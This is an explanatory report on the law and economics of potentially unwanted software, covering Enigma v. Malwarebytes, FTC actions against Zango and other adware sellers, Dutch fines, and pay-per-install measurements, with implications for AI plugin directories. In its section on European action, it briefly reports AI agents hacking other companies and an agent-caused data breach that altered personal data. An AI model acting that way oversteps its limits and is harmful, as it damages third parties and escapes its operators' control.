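On October 5, 2016, Malwarebytes adopted tougher criteria for PUPs and began to flag two Enigma programs, SpyHunter 4 and RegHunter 2, as PUPs and "threats". The new criteria included negative feedback from users, and Malwarebytes said it would also use its judgment on programs that did not neatly fit the criteria. Enigma sued two days later.

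Malwarebytes said that the programs were "scareware", which presents harmless files as alarming problems so that people will pay for a fix. Enigma said that the new criteria were a pretext for retaliating over its earlier lawsuit against Bleeping Computer, a review website that allegedly earned commissions from Malwarebytes.

In December Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' products so that SpyHunter could run. Malwarebytes then blocked Enigma's web addresses with the message "Malicious Website Blocked". It later unblocked them.

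A district court dismissed *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* in 2017, holding that Malwarebytes was immune under *Zango*. In 2019, two of three Ninth Circuit judges reversed the dismissal, holding that Section 230 does not protect blocking driven by "anticompetitive animus". They said *Zango* had not settled the question because the parties in that case were not competitors and the company Zango had given up its argument about what "objectionable" means.

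The majority relied on the statute's stated policy goals, which include preserving a competitive market and giving users more control. It reasoned that users who choose a security product expect it to block what they don't want, not to suppress its maker's rivals. Judge Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the text protects the blocking of whatever a provider considers objectionable and makes no exception for competitors. In her view, the majority's real complaint was that Congress had written the law too broadly.

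The exception is narrower than Enigma wanted. Enigma argued that "otherwise objectionable" should cover only material similar to the sexual, violent or harassing content that the statute lists. The majority rejected that reading and suggested that spam, malware and adware could all qualify. A security company that flags an unrelated firm's toolbar therefore keeps a strong defense. However, a competitor can get past that defense, at least at first, by plausibly alleging an anticompetitive motive. At that early stage a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the Ninth Circuit did not find that Malwarebytes had such a motive.

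**The 2023 ruling on facts and opinions.** The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020, which left Malwarebytes without immunity, so the company argued that its labels were opinions. Enigma's main claim was under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue over false statements of fact in advertising, but not over opinions. The district court accepted Malwarebytes's argument in August 2021 and dismissed the case again. The law professor Eric Goldman correctly predicted another appeal in *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help* (2021).

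In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2023), a different Ninth Circuit panel reversed most of the dismissal, again by two votes to one. The majority held that "malicious" and "threat" can be statements of fact when a security company applies them to software, because a reasonable person would take them to mean that the company had found malware. The majority said that whether a program is malware is largely an objective question about whether someone built it to gain unauthorized access for a harmful purpose.

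The court treated the PUP label differently. In a footnote, it called "potentially unwanted program" "too vague to be considered a factual assertion", so that label alone could not support the false-advertising claim. Judge Bumatay, who dissented, agreed on this point, noting that "potentially" signals uncertainty and "unwanted" is a personal judgment. The vagueness that 180solutions had complained about in the Anti-Spyware Coalition's risk model thus gave companies applying the label a legal advantage.

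But the advantage has limits, because the court also let Enigma proceed under New York law with a claim that Malwarebytes had wrongfully interfered with its business relations. Enigma based that claim partly on the PUP label, as well as on the "threat" label and the automatic blocking and quarantining of its programs. A cautious label may not help much if the security software also disables the product. The court did uphold the dismissal of a related claim, because Enigma had not identified any customer who broke a contract.

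Bumatay, in dissent, would have dismissed all the claims. He argued that all three terms describe points on a spectrum, with "no verifiable line to cross". He noted that Malwarebytes' user guide described PUPs as non-malware and stated that some "threats" were not malicious, and that the company had called Enigma's web addresses malicious, but not its programs. The majority answered that Malwarebytes treated PUP detections as malware by default, and that Enigma's customers had understood them as warnings of malware.

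Malwarebytes moved again to dismiss the case, arguing that a warning inside its own product was not an advertisement and that it had disclosed what its terms meant. Judge Davila, who had dismissed the case twice, refused this time. The Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*, dated June 6, 2024, noted that the labels appeared in a free trial, beside a button marked "Upgrade Now". In that setting, the warning about a rival could also promote Malwarebytes' paid product.

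Davila distinguished the earlier case between New.net and Lavasoft. In that case, the court had compared free anti-spyware software to a magazine that evaluates consumer goods, and New.net sold domain names, not a competing security product. Davila also thought it was too early to judge whether Malwarebytes' published definitions had prevented confusion. Enigma said it had received hundreds of complaints from users, some of whom wrote that Malwarebytes had detected Enigma's programs as malware.

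Three claims remained after the order: false advertising, deceptive business practices under New York law, and interference with business relations. The order is the latest ruling found, and the case may have settled or progressed since. When it was issued, nearly eight years after Enigma sued, no court had decided whether Enigma's programs deserved the labels or why Malwarebytes had applied them.

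### Whether the rulings discourage honest labels

Goldman has criticised the Ninth Circuit at every stage. He is not a neutral observer, since he helped file briefs supporting Malwarebytes in the case. In *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, he made two main objections to the 2023 ruling. First, he agreed with Bumatay that threats lie on a spectrum, and he pointed out that the majority's own definition of malware depends on vague words such as "disruptive" and "nefarious".

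His second objection was that the cost of years of litigation may lead even a company that would eventually win to approve software when in doubt. Sellers could exploit this by presenting themselves as competitors. Scareware sellers could do this especially easily, because their products already claim to be security software.

The majority had answered the first objection in its reply to Bumatay. It said judges are not cybersecurity experts and should not assume, before hearing evidence, that the industry's terms have no settled meaning. Enigma would still have to prove that the labels were false. The majority added that Malwarebytes was free to say its product was better than Enigma's, because that is an opinion. The First Amendment does not protect a company that misleads customers about the facts to take business from a rival.

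This answer is reasonable for a word like "malicious", which most people would take as an accusation. It is less convincing for "threat", which security products apply to many kinds of software. It also does not address the cost of reaching trial. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, is more favorable to the majority's caution about extending speech rights to technology companies, but agrees with Goldman that liability for borderline decisions could make security companies avoid risk.

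Goldman's criticism of the 2024 order, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, is narrower and harder to answer. He observed that the same warning appears in the free trial and the paid product. If the warning is an advertisement only before the customer pays, the same words have two legal statuses. If it is always an advertisement, a court could treat every warning in the product as advertising. He compared the warning to an excerpt that criticises a rival publisher and is used to promote the book it comes from.

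Goldman also predicted that most security companies will never again label another security company's product as malicious, a threat or a PUP. He offered no data, and he had earlier predicted, wrongly, that the district court would dismiss the case a third time. Malwarebytes' own conduct was mixed. According to Enigma's complaint, Malwarebytes began to flag the new SpyHunter 5 as a PUP and a threat about two months after its release in June 2018, while the lawsuit was under way. But it stopped calling Enigma's websites malicious. One company's behaviour before the 2019 ruling is weak evidence of how the industry has behaved since.

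### What the cases imply for host platforms

None of these courts considered a directory of AI plugins, so applying their rulings to host platforms requires inference. The conflict of interest is similar, though. If the company behind an assistant offers its own email connector and labels a competitor's as dangerous, the warning may be correct, but the company also gains if users believe it.

Section 230 may protect the host less than it protected Kaspersky. People install antivirus software to block things, but they choose an assistant for other reasons and may never learn which plugins it has excluded. This makes the assistant more like Fisher's imaginary browser. Removing a plugin from the host's own directory also looks more like restricting access directly than giving users a filtering tool, so the first provision, which requires good faith, might apply instead. Under either provision,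 a court that follows the 2019 ruling could refuse to dismiss the suit early if the developer plausibly alleged that the host removed the plugin to protect its own connector.

The wording of the label would matter too. "Malicious", one of ClawHub's four audit results, is the kind of term the 2023 majority considered factual. "Review" is probably safer because it only means that the user should look at the findings. A host could also state a specific fact, such as that a connector sends messages to an analytics company, which would be more useful to the user than a vague label. The developer could challenge that statement if it were false, but the host could defend it with a record of the traffic.

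Placement is easier to control. A host that displayed a warning about a competitor next to a button for its own connector would recreate the "Upgrade Now" problem. The host could instead show the warning without promotion, or list several alternatives by a neutral rule.

The host could also reduce suspicion about its motives before any dispute began. Malwarebytes was vulnerable partly because it flagged a competitor immediately after rewriting its criteria, when the two were already in conflict over Bleeping Computer. A host would be less exposed if it had already published its tests, applied them to its own plugins and kept the evidence for each decision. Outside review would help more. These steps would not guarantee immunity, since a developer could still allege a hidden motive.

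Host platforms have an advantage over antivirus companies such as McAfee, whose rules Claria never agreed to, because plugin developers accept the directory's terms. Anthropic's terms allow the company to remove software at any time and for any reason. Such terms may defeat some claims about removal, but they would not excuse a false public statement, so the legally cautious choice may be to remove a competitor's plugin without saying why. People who had already connected the plugin to their email would then get no explanation of what it had been doing with their data.

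## Enforcement by regulators and its delays

In lawsuits like Enigma's, courts decide what a security company may call a program, but they don't make the seller change the program or give back what it earned. In the United States, that job fell mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The FTC brought its first spyware case in 2004 and had brought eleven by June 2008, all under a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that is decades older than the web.

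### The FTC's three principles

In *Finding the Solutions to Fight Spyware*, a speech to the Anti-Spyware Coalition, Federal Trade Commission chairman Deborah Platt Majoras (2006) drew three principles from the agency's early spyware cases.

- **The computer belongs to the consumer.** A distributor may not help itself to the machine. Seismic Entertainment allegedly used a flaw in Internet Explorer to install software that changed people's home pages, displayed pop-ups and let in more programs.
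- **Sellers may not bury important terms.** Advertising.com offered a free security program. It allegedly disclosed only in the licence agreement that the program came with software that tracked browsing and displayed advertisements.
- **The consumer must be able to remove the program.** Odysseus Marketing offered software that supposedly made file-sharing anonymous. It allegedly installed other programs that the standard Windows tool could not remove, and the company's own removal instructions did not work.

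Seismic's software was installed without users' knowledge, as malware is. The rules on buried terms and software removal matter more for potentially unwanted programs, because they apply even when the user clicked "Accept".

These principles are based on two legal tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading point is material, meaning likely to affect their choice. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was harmed. When a software trade group questioned this, the FTC (2007) replied that a finding of materiality already implies that injury is likely.

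A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. The injury can be fairly mundane. In the case against Zango, the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* counted as injury the time and money people spent finding and removing the software.

The trade group also feared that the FTC was banning disclosures that appear only in a licence agreement. The agency said it would judge such disclosures case by case, according to the overall impression a consumer gets, and warned that a licence agreement alone might not correct a misleading offer. A seller whose licence agreement satisfied McAfee could therefore still break US law.

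In other respects the law is more lenient than the PUP rules. Enternet Media's software tracked browsing, changed home pages and added a toolbar. The Center for Democracy and Technology's report *Spyware Enforcement* (2008) interprets the FTC's complaint as objecting to the concealment of these functions rather than the functions themselves. Lydia Parnes, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said "so be it" of people who choose to receive pop-up ads. An honestly described bundle would therefore probably be legal, although Microsoft would label it a PUA.

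### The Zango settlement

The FTC filed a complaint against Zango, formerly 180solutions, which later lost to Kaspersky in court. According to the complaint, Zango distributed its adware from at least 2002 through 2005 mainly through affiliates, who recruited sub-affiliates. These distributors offered free games, screensavers and browser upgrades with the adware attached. Some never mentioned the adware, some mentioned it only behind inconspicuous links, and some installed it through security holes.

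The FTC also alleged that Zango made the adware hard to remove by giving files names that resembled parts of Windows, supplying uninstall tools that failed, and leaving behind code that could secretly reinstall the program. According to the FTC, the adware was installed more than 70 million times on US consumers' computers and displayed 6.9 billion pop-ups, or roughly 100 per installation.

The settlement, which the FTC announced in November 2006, required Zango to:

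- stop contacting any computer that had received the adware before January 1, 2006
- obtain "express consent", meaning a click after a prominent disclosure that is separate from the licence agreement
- identify its advertisements and provide a working way to uninstall the software
- run a program to make affiliates obtain express consent, and monitor its distribution network
- pay $3 million

Because Zango had a duty to police its affiliates, it could not comply by behaving well itself while paying others who did not. The complaint alleged that the company knew, or should have known, that many affiliates gave users too little notice.

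Zango had already tried a technical fix. From January 2006 it required its distributors to use a new installer, S3, with a consent box that they supposedly could not turn off. *Nonconsensual 180 Installations Continue, Despite 180's "S3" Screen* (Edelman, 2006) described a video of an installation on February 17 in which a distributor's software faked the user's click. The licence agreement appeared for a fraction of a second, according to eWEEK, and a company spokesman accepted Edelman's analysis. A seller's log of accepted agreements is therefore weak evidence that people agreed.

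Zango claimed that it had met the main standards of its proposed FTC settlement since January 1, 2006. Edelman and Howes (2006), in *Bad Practices Continue at Zango, Notwithstanding Proposed FTC Settlement and Zango's Claims*, tested that claim in November, while the settlement was still open for public comment. In about ten hours, they found enough evidence to report eight types of violation.

A site called Msnemotions installed Zango's software without disclosure, though it displayed no advertisements during the test. Another distributor first mentioned Zango on the 44th screen of a licence agreement, after an unrelated open-source licence. CDT separately found that 39 pop-ups, about 10% of those in its recent tests, lacked the required label.

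Zango was itself to blame for some misleading installations. One installer came from its own servers and opened inside Windows Media Player when a person was trying to watch a video. The button that started the installation was labeled "Play Now". In the installer window, Zango mentioned "advertisements" but not pop-ups, and did not disclose that it would receive details of the person's browsing.

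The settlement was still a proposal, so Zango was not yet technically violating an order. The FTC made the settlement final, without changes, on March 7, 2007. In its reply to Howes, the FTC (2007) agreed that it would have to be vigilant, asked the two researchers to keep reporting problems, and noted that Zango would now face civil penalties for violations.

The researchers had also described a worm on MySpace that led people to a pornographic site, where some videos required Zango's adware. Visitors received proper notice before installing it, so the order probably did not cover this practice. The FTC replied that it could bring a new case if Zango took part in such deception.

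**The size of the payment.** Edelman and Howes thought that Zango had earned far more than $3 million in profit. The company had told a reporter that it took in $100,000 a day, which would make the payment about a month's revenue. It also works out at about four cents per US installation. In 2003 a member of the company's staff had offered distributors seven cents for each one, according to Edelman (2004), in *Who Profits from Security Holes?*

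The FTC called the researchers' estimate speculative and said it had used confidential financial records, which outsiders cannot check. The similar case of Direct Revenue, another adware company, makes the researchers' criticism more plausible. Edelman reported in *Direct Revenue's Dirty Documents* that internal records obtained by New York's attorney general showed revenue of $39 million and expenses of $13 million for 2004. Direct Revenue later paid the FTC $1.5 million, less than 6% of its 2004 profit.

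The underlying problem was that the FTC could recover a company's gains but could not fine it for a first offence. The *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2008), delivered to a Senate committee in June, asked Congress for the power to seek civil penalties in spyware cases. Victims had often bought nothing that could be refunded, and their harm was hard to quantify.

### Classification lag for Zango and InstallCore

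Classification lag is the time before a security company labels a practice plus the time between the label and enforcement. InstallCore, an installer made by the Israeli company ironSource, is a useful comparison with Zango because it was closer to a pure potentially unwanted program. The company earned commissions when users accepted extra software or a new default search engine.

| Stage | Zango | InstallCore |
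|---|---|---|
| Practice began | 2002 or earlier | Early 2011 |
| Earliest label found | By November 2004 | August 2012 |
| Action by a regulator | Settlement in November 2006, final in March 2007 | None reported |
| Practice to label | Up to about three years, counting from 2002 | About a year and a half |
| Label to enforcement | At least two years | No enforcement; the owner closed the product after eight years |

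Security companies were quick to label Zango once researchers had published evidence. Edelman reported in July 2004 that the company's software was reaching computers through security holes. When he visited a single web page that November, at least 16 programs installed themselves on his test computer, and the anti-spyware program Ad-Aware identified Zango's software among them. Ad-Aware was therefore detecting the software within four months of his July report, and may have started earlier.

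The company already knew of complaints by April 2004, when its chief executive acknowledged in an interview that some users did not know how they had got its older product, n-CASE, and presented the new one as an improvement. Nearly a year later, Edelman (2005) found in *180 Talks a Big Talk, but Doesn't Deliver* that the software was still often installing without notice or consent. The FTC did not settle with the company until almost two years after that.

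Most of the delay in labelling InstallCore came before the security company Trend Micro had a sample to examine. Camba, an analyst there, recorded that the first samples arrived on August 8, 2012, and that an update dated August 9 could detect the program. His entry also lists names that Kaspersky, ESET and Fortinet used for it. Manahan, also of Trend Micro, analysed a second version, which took a week from sample to detection.

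Camba's entry also suggests why regulators might not have acted against InstallCore. The installer asked whether the user wanted a Babylon toolbar and another program, and installed them only if the user agreed. It came with its own uninstaller, which Trend Micro told customers to use. The FTC therefore had much less to object to than it did with Zango, unless it could show that the offers themselves misled people.

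Pressure from other companies helped end InstallCore. Globes' *Giving up its cash cow paved ironSource's way to NYSE* describes the practice as legal but widely criticised, and reports growing restrictions from Microsoft and Google. Microsoft was warning users about InstallCore by 2016. ironSource closed it in late 2020, before a stock market listing that valued the company at $11.1 billion. The company's revenue from personal computers had fallen by about a third that year while its mobile business was growing fast, so pressure over the "potentially unwanted" label was only one reason to stop.

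The conflict of interest from the lawsuits appears here too. Sources close to ironSource claimed that Microsoft was really fighting an installer that often switched users to Google's services. ironSource also worked closely with Google's policy staff and, according to Globes, frequently influenced the rules Google was writing for companies like ironSource.

### Whether labels led to enforcement

The FTC's published account of the Zango case describes what the affiliates disclosed, what the software did and why people could not remove it. It does not mention any security company's classification, though one might expect regulators to cite such labels if they had prompted the cases. CDT's table of the eleven FTC cases also lists conduct, such as hiding adware in a licence agreement or continuing an installation after the user had declined.

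New York's complaint against Direct Revenue relied on the state's own test installations and on internal company documents. The FTC also acted against Sony BMG, whose music CDs installed copy-protection software without adequate notice. Sony BMG was not an adware company, but its software raised the same disclosure and removal problems.

CDT's table cannot show how often labelled software broke the law, because CDT included only cases that fitted the Anti-Spyware Coalition's definition. Public documents do not show how the FTC chose its targets, and its staff may have started with programs that security companies were detecting. There is better support for the conclusion that labels did not serve as the legal evidence. InstallCore's eight years under a label also suggest that a label alone was not enough to prompt a case.

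People who labelled unwanted software helped the FTC. Howes analysed such software for Sunbelt, and the FTC asked him and Edelman to keep reporting on Zango. They provided videos and screenshots of particular installations, which an investigator could repeat, and this evidence was much more useful than a database entry reading "adware" would have been.

Enforcement also helped the companies that applied labels. Howes told Naraine (2005), in *Anti-Spyware Suits*, that adware companies had been sending legal threats to anyone who publicly criticised them. He said the adware companies hurried to change how they installed their software after New York's attorney general sued the adware distributor Intermix. Howes opposed these companies, but some were indeed cutting off rogue distributors by then.

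In two other cases, the FTC alleged that MaxTheater and Trustsoft falsely told people that their computers contained spyware and then sold them removal products for $30 to $40 each. Trustsoft's scans labeled innocuous software as spyware. Together the two sellers had to give up nearly $2 million. A regulator can therefore act against false warnings without waiting for a competitor to bring a lawsuit like Enigma's.

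In its 2008 statement to the Senate, the FTC said it believed that the prevalence of pop-ups from nuisance adware "has been dramatically reduced". It based this on its "investigative experience" and gave no figures. The agency was in a good position to notice such a change, but it was also defending its record before the committee that was considering giving it new powers.

Even if the fall was real, the FTC's cases may not have caused most of it. Microsoft had fixed the security hole that Edelman used in his 2004 test, browsers were blocking more downloads, and private lawyers had begun class actions against adware companies. The statement also covered only pop-up adware. InstallCore came out about three years after the statement, and later measurements found PUPs on a large share of computers.

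### The DollarRevenue fines in the Netherlands

European regulators could impose fines, but a Dutch case shows how they could lose them. In November 2007 OPTA, the Dutch telecommunications regulator, fined three companies and their two directors a total of €1 million. They operated together as DollarRevenue, one of the distributors that Edelman and Howes had caught downloading Zango's installer without consent.

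OPTA's *Fine of EUR 1 million for distributing undesired software* describes more than 450 million program files on 22 million computers in the Netherlands and elsewhere. The software displayed pop-ups, added search toolbars and had no uninstall function. Some people received it in misleading downloads, and others through botnets (networks of hijacked computers) without doing anything. The regulator mentioned hundreds of online complaints and placed DollarRevenue among the top ten international distributors of spyware, a ranking that comes closer than anything else in these cases to using a label as evidence.

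A Rotterdam court upheld most of the decision in 2010. On June 20, 2013, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal cancelled all the fines, and no further appeal was possible. Computable's *CBb vernietigt megaboete spywareverspreiders* (2013) gives three reasons:

- The Dutch rule protected only users in the Netherlands, even if someone installed the software from there onto computers abroad.
- The offenders were the affiliates who placed the first program on each computer. DollarRevenue's software then arrived automatically, which did not make the companies offenders.
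- Dutch law did not allow fines for joint offenders until July 2009, after the conduct had ended.

The tribunal agreed that someone had broken the rules but disagreed with the regulator about who was responsible. The FTC had dealt with this problem by making Zango answer for its affiliates. Regulators can pursue affiliates one by one, but this is slow. According to a decision from ACM, OPTA's successor, officials found one affiliate only because DollarRevenue's own records showed payments to that person.

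The change in Dutch law on joint offenders may make a similar case easier to win today. But the same question of who is responsible could arise when one AI plugin installs another. If the law holds only the first installer responsible, the author who benefits from the second plugin could escape liability.

### Action on AI plugins in 2025 and 2026

No author of an AI assistant plugin is known to have received a formal penalty in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom in 2025 or 2026. Regulators have focused mainly on the companies that make assistants and on exaggerated claims about what AI products can do.

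**United States.** The FTC filed three cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In one, the agency said the company Growth Cave had misrepresented its "AI software" to consumers. The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Neither the cases nor the subpoenas were about what third-party plugins do with users' data.

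In 2024 the FTC took action against the antivirus company Avast for selling its users' browsing data. Avast had first used an algorithm to remove names and other identifiers, but the agency still considered the data sensitive because of what it reveals about people (Fortune, 2024). A plugin author who sells supposedly anonymous conversations could face the same argument.

The older principles might apply to a browser extension called Urban VPN Proxy, which promised to protect people's online identity. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an update on July 9, 2025, made it collect users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by default. Researchers at Koi Security exposed this about five months later, in December. By then the extension had more than seven million users and was sending the conversations to a data broker.

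Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) described the extension's collection of chats as "technically disclosed" but far outside what users expected. The FTC made a similar objection to Advertising.com, which also promised protection and allegedly disclosed its tracking in the small print. The extension seems to fit the deception test, since people who install a privacy tool would presumably want to know that it copies their conversations. Unfairness might be harder to prove. An extension is usually easy to remove, unlike Zango's adware, so the FTC would have to show injury from the loss of the data itself.

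The principle about installation fits this case less well, because these users had chosen to install the extension and an update later added the objectionable function. Zango's order tied express consent to the moment of download or installation, so an order for plugins would need to require new consent when a plugin's data practices change.

**European Union.** The Dutch data protection authority issued a formal warning about OpenClaw and similar agents on February 12, 2026. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan Horse for hackers* (2026) lists data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access among the risks. The warning advised against using the software and did not penalise any plugin author.

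Vermorel, writing on a personal website, says the authority also estimated that about 20% of ClawHub's plugins contain malware. Of the skills it analysed, ESET classed only about 0.3% as malicious. The two figures must come from very different samples or definitions, and the higher one needs better support before anyone relies on it.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has come closest of any regulator to addressing the risks of connectors. In its *statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), published on December 4, the commission warned that connecting an agent to email or direct messages opens up some of a person's most private data. Connecting an agent also exposes the people who write to that person, who probably don't know the agent exists. Several large technology companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained this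 way, and the commission secured commitments that they would not.

In that case the regulator acted before the training began, so users did not have to wait years for enforcement as they did with Zango. But the commission was negotiating with a few companies it already supervised. It announced no commitments from plugin developers, who are far more numerous and may be hard to identify.

Other European action has focused on the agents themselves. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection authority received its first notification of a breach carried out by an AI agent, which changed personal data and accessed invoices. The EU's AI Office has been examining OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Formal probes could open in December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing'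 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

No UK action against a plugin or its author has turned up, though a regulator's own statement that it has brought none would be stronger evidence. UK data protection law applies to a plugin author who decides how and why to use people's personal data, as the General Data Protection Regulation does in the EU.

### Whether frontier AI laws reach plugin authors

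The new laws on frontier AI mostly do not cover plugin authors, because someone who writes a skill or runs an email connector does not train a frontier model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some of its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, are also aimed at large frontier developers.

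These laws also address a different kind of harm. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A shopping plugin that passes conversations to an advertiser would fall far below that threshold. The law applies to OpenAI and Anthropic because of the models they train, and it does not regulate how they run their plugin directories.

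In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the models' providers, but other parts of the Act could apply to a plugin that is itself an AI system. These boundaries are still unsettled. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach even in the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries.

That leaves consumer protection and data protection law, which have no minimum size for a company or a model, but regulators have limited capacity to enforce them. The FTC brought eleven spyware cases in about four years, while ESET flagged about 25,000 skills as suspicious in a single analysis. Even if only a small fraction of those skills broke the law, regulators could pursue very few of their authors. They would probably get further by requiring host platforms to police plugins, much as the FTC required Zango to police its affiliates.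 However, Zango paid its distributors and had allegedly ignored what they were doing. A platform that merely lists a free plugin has a weaker connection to the author's conduct, so regulators might need a new law to make it police plugins.

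## Measurements of unwanted software on real computers

In 2016, Kotzias and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of how common PUPs were. They found that PUPs were still on more than half of a large sample of computers in 2013 and 2014, several years after the FTC reported a dramatic fall in nuisance pop-ups.

### PUPs on 3.9 million Windows computers

The data came from Symantec customers who had agreed to share it. It covered 3.9 million Windows computers from January 2013 to July 2014. Each entry recorded that a program file had arrived on a computer and, where possible, who had signed the file and which program had downloaded it. The researchers did not have the files themselves.

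The researchers classed a file as a potentially unwanted program (PUP) if it had a valid digital signature and at least four antivirus engines flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of companies' scanners on each file. Requiring four engines reduces the effect of one company's mistake. They used the signature to separate PUPs from malware. Earlier research had found that most signed files with such detections were PUPs, because the companies that issue signing certificates check identities and few malware authors pass those checks.

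To estimate prevalence, the researchers looked at publishers instead of individual files. They identified 915 publishers for whom more than 5% of the checked files failed the four-engine test, then counted the computers that had at least one program from any of these publishers. There were 2.1 million, or 54% of the sample.

Kotzias and colleagues call this a lower bound because it leaves out computers that had only unsigned PUPs. A study by Google and New York University, published the same year, found that only 58% of the programs that installers offered to users were signed (Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues, in *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*).

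But counting by publisher could also make the figure too high. Once a publisher passed the 5% threshold, all of its signed programs counted, including those that no engine had flagged. BitTorrent was one of the 20 most common "PUP publishers". Engines had flagged 40% of its files, but many people installed its file-sharing program on purpose. The 54% is therefore the share of computers with software from a publisher of PUPs, and some of those computers may have had no software that their owners would object to.

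Some of these publishers were very large. Perion, an Israeli company that had taken over the Conduit toolbar, had programs on a million of the computers, making it the 15th most common software publisher of any kind, ahead of NVIDIA. ironSource, the maker of InstallCore, was on 332,000 computers, or 8.5% of the sample, even though Trend Micro had begun to detect InstallCore several months before the study period started.

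### How one PUP led to another

The records also show that most PUP downloads with an identified source came from another PUP that was already running. The researchers could identify the signed program responsible for 28.6 million of the 40.1 million PUP downloads. They report that other PUPs were responsible for 65% of these 28.6 million, but their own counts give 74% (21.2 million). They seem to have divided the other 7.4 million downloads, which came from browsers and other benign programs, by the wrong total.

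The study identified 24 pay-per-install services, the middlemen that software makers pay to get their programs installed. These services accounted for 7.3 million downloads, just over a quarter of those with an identifiable source. Software makers that recruited distributors directly accounted for another 19%.

Malware mostly spread in other ways. The researchers looked for 70 known malware families and found that this malware had downloaded PUPs about 11,000 times, or 0.03% of all PUP downloads, and that PUPs had downloaded it 5,586 times. The search would have missed malware outside those families, but the overlap is so small that the PUP and malware trades were probably largely separate.

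Price may be one reason, since networks that silently installed malware paid distributors between 1 and 18 cents per installation, far less than pay-per-install services paid in rich countries. The services also had a reputation to protect with antivirus companies. Action against a few dozen middlemen could therefore reach many PUPs while barely affecting malware, which supports having a separate category for PUPs.

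### Who paid whom

In a pay-per-install deal, a software maker, called the advertiser, pays a service to distribute its program. The service supplies an installer that bundles a distributor's free software with offers for the advertiser's program. If a user accepts an offer and the installation succeeds, the service pays the distributor.

In June 2016, three services advertised an average payment to distributors of $1.30 for each installation in the United States. The average was $0.80 in the United Kingdom, and the lowest rates, in Asia and Africa, were between one and three cents.

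Suppose that 10,000 people in the United States run a distributor's installer for a free video player, and 3,000 of them accept one offer each. At $1.30 per accepted offer, the distributor earns $3,900. It gets the same payment whether or not the person understood the offer, so if a more confusing screen leads another 3,000 people to click "Accept", its income doubles to $7,800.

The advertiser pays more than $1.30 per installation, because the service keeps a share, and has to earn that money back from the user. Of the 30 most common advertisers, 18 installed browser add-ons, which made money mainly from advertisements and redirected searches. Others sold programs they claimed would speed up the computer. Thomas and colleagues found such programs priced at $30 to $40, and one maker, Uniblue, offered its sales partners a 70% commission. A partner would get $24.50 on a $35 sale, so if it bought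 installations at $1.30 each, about one in 19 would have to lead to a sale for it to break even. An alarming message about the state of the computer would make a sale more likely.

Kotzias and Caballero (2017), in *An Analysis of Pay-per-install Economics Using Entity Graphs*, used company filings to study three Spanish operations that each ran their own pay-per-install service. Between 2008 and 2015, the three took in €202.5 million and made a net profit of €23 million, or about 11% of revenue. Pay-per-install brought in 90% of revenue at one operation but only 28% at another.

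One to six people ran each operation, through 15 to 32 companies. Most were shell companies with no employees, which the operators used to obtain signing certificates. This would have made it easy to switch to a new name after an antivirus company blocked an old one. The sample is small and comes from one country. The companies also traded with one another and put most of their costs under vague headings. Still, the low margins suggest that defences did not have to block every installation to make the business unprofitable.

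### Browser warnings and evasion

For a year starting in January 2015, Thomas and colleagues queried four large pay-per-install networks every hour and recorded which programs they were offering. In a typical week the networks carried about 160 families of software, and 59% of them were flagged by at least one antivirus engine. That share ranged from 20% at OpenCandy to 85% at InstallMonetizer.

The same networks also distributed well-known programs, including the Opera browser, Skype and four antivirus products. One of the four was Lavasoft's Ad-Aware, which had detected Zango's adware in 2004. The researchers could not tell whether the antivirus companies or independent sales partners had bought these installations.

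By the second half of 2015, Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns people about dangerous sites and downloads, covered unwanted software in Chrome and Firefox. In an average week during that period, it showed 35 million warnings about downloads linked to pay-per-install services and 28 million full-page warnings about sites that distributed them. Together, these were nearly three times the number of malware warnings. But these figures do not show how many computers had PUPs, because one person may see many warnings and the total rises when Google gets better at detection.

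The Chrome Cleanup Tool, which removed unwanted programs from Windows, came closer to counting installations. It found tens of millions during the year, though it could count the same computer twice. Of the 15 most common families, 14 were paying for installations through the four networks, but some copies may have been installed in other ways.

The networks worked to avoid detection. About 20% of the products came with instructions not to offer them on computers running certain antivirus programs. Symantec's was among the programs most often avoided, so records from Symantec's customers may omit PUPs that other people received. Two of the networks typically abandoned a download page within hours. When Google extended its scanning to new kinds of files, the networks changed how they packaged their installers.

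The trouble these sellers took to hide their software from antivirus companies and Google is good evidence that the warnings hurt their business. They could instead have made the software more acceptable to users.

### What reduced PUPs on computers

The Spanish operations' revenue and profits peaked in 2013 and fell sharply from mid-2014, when several companies introduced new defences. The pay-per-install market had not recovered by the time Kotzias (2017) presented the results. The researchers attribute the fall to those defences. The timing fits, and they also had auditors' reports that explained some of the large changes in revenue.

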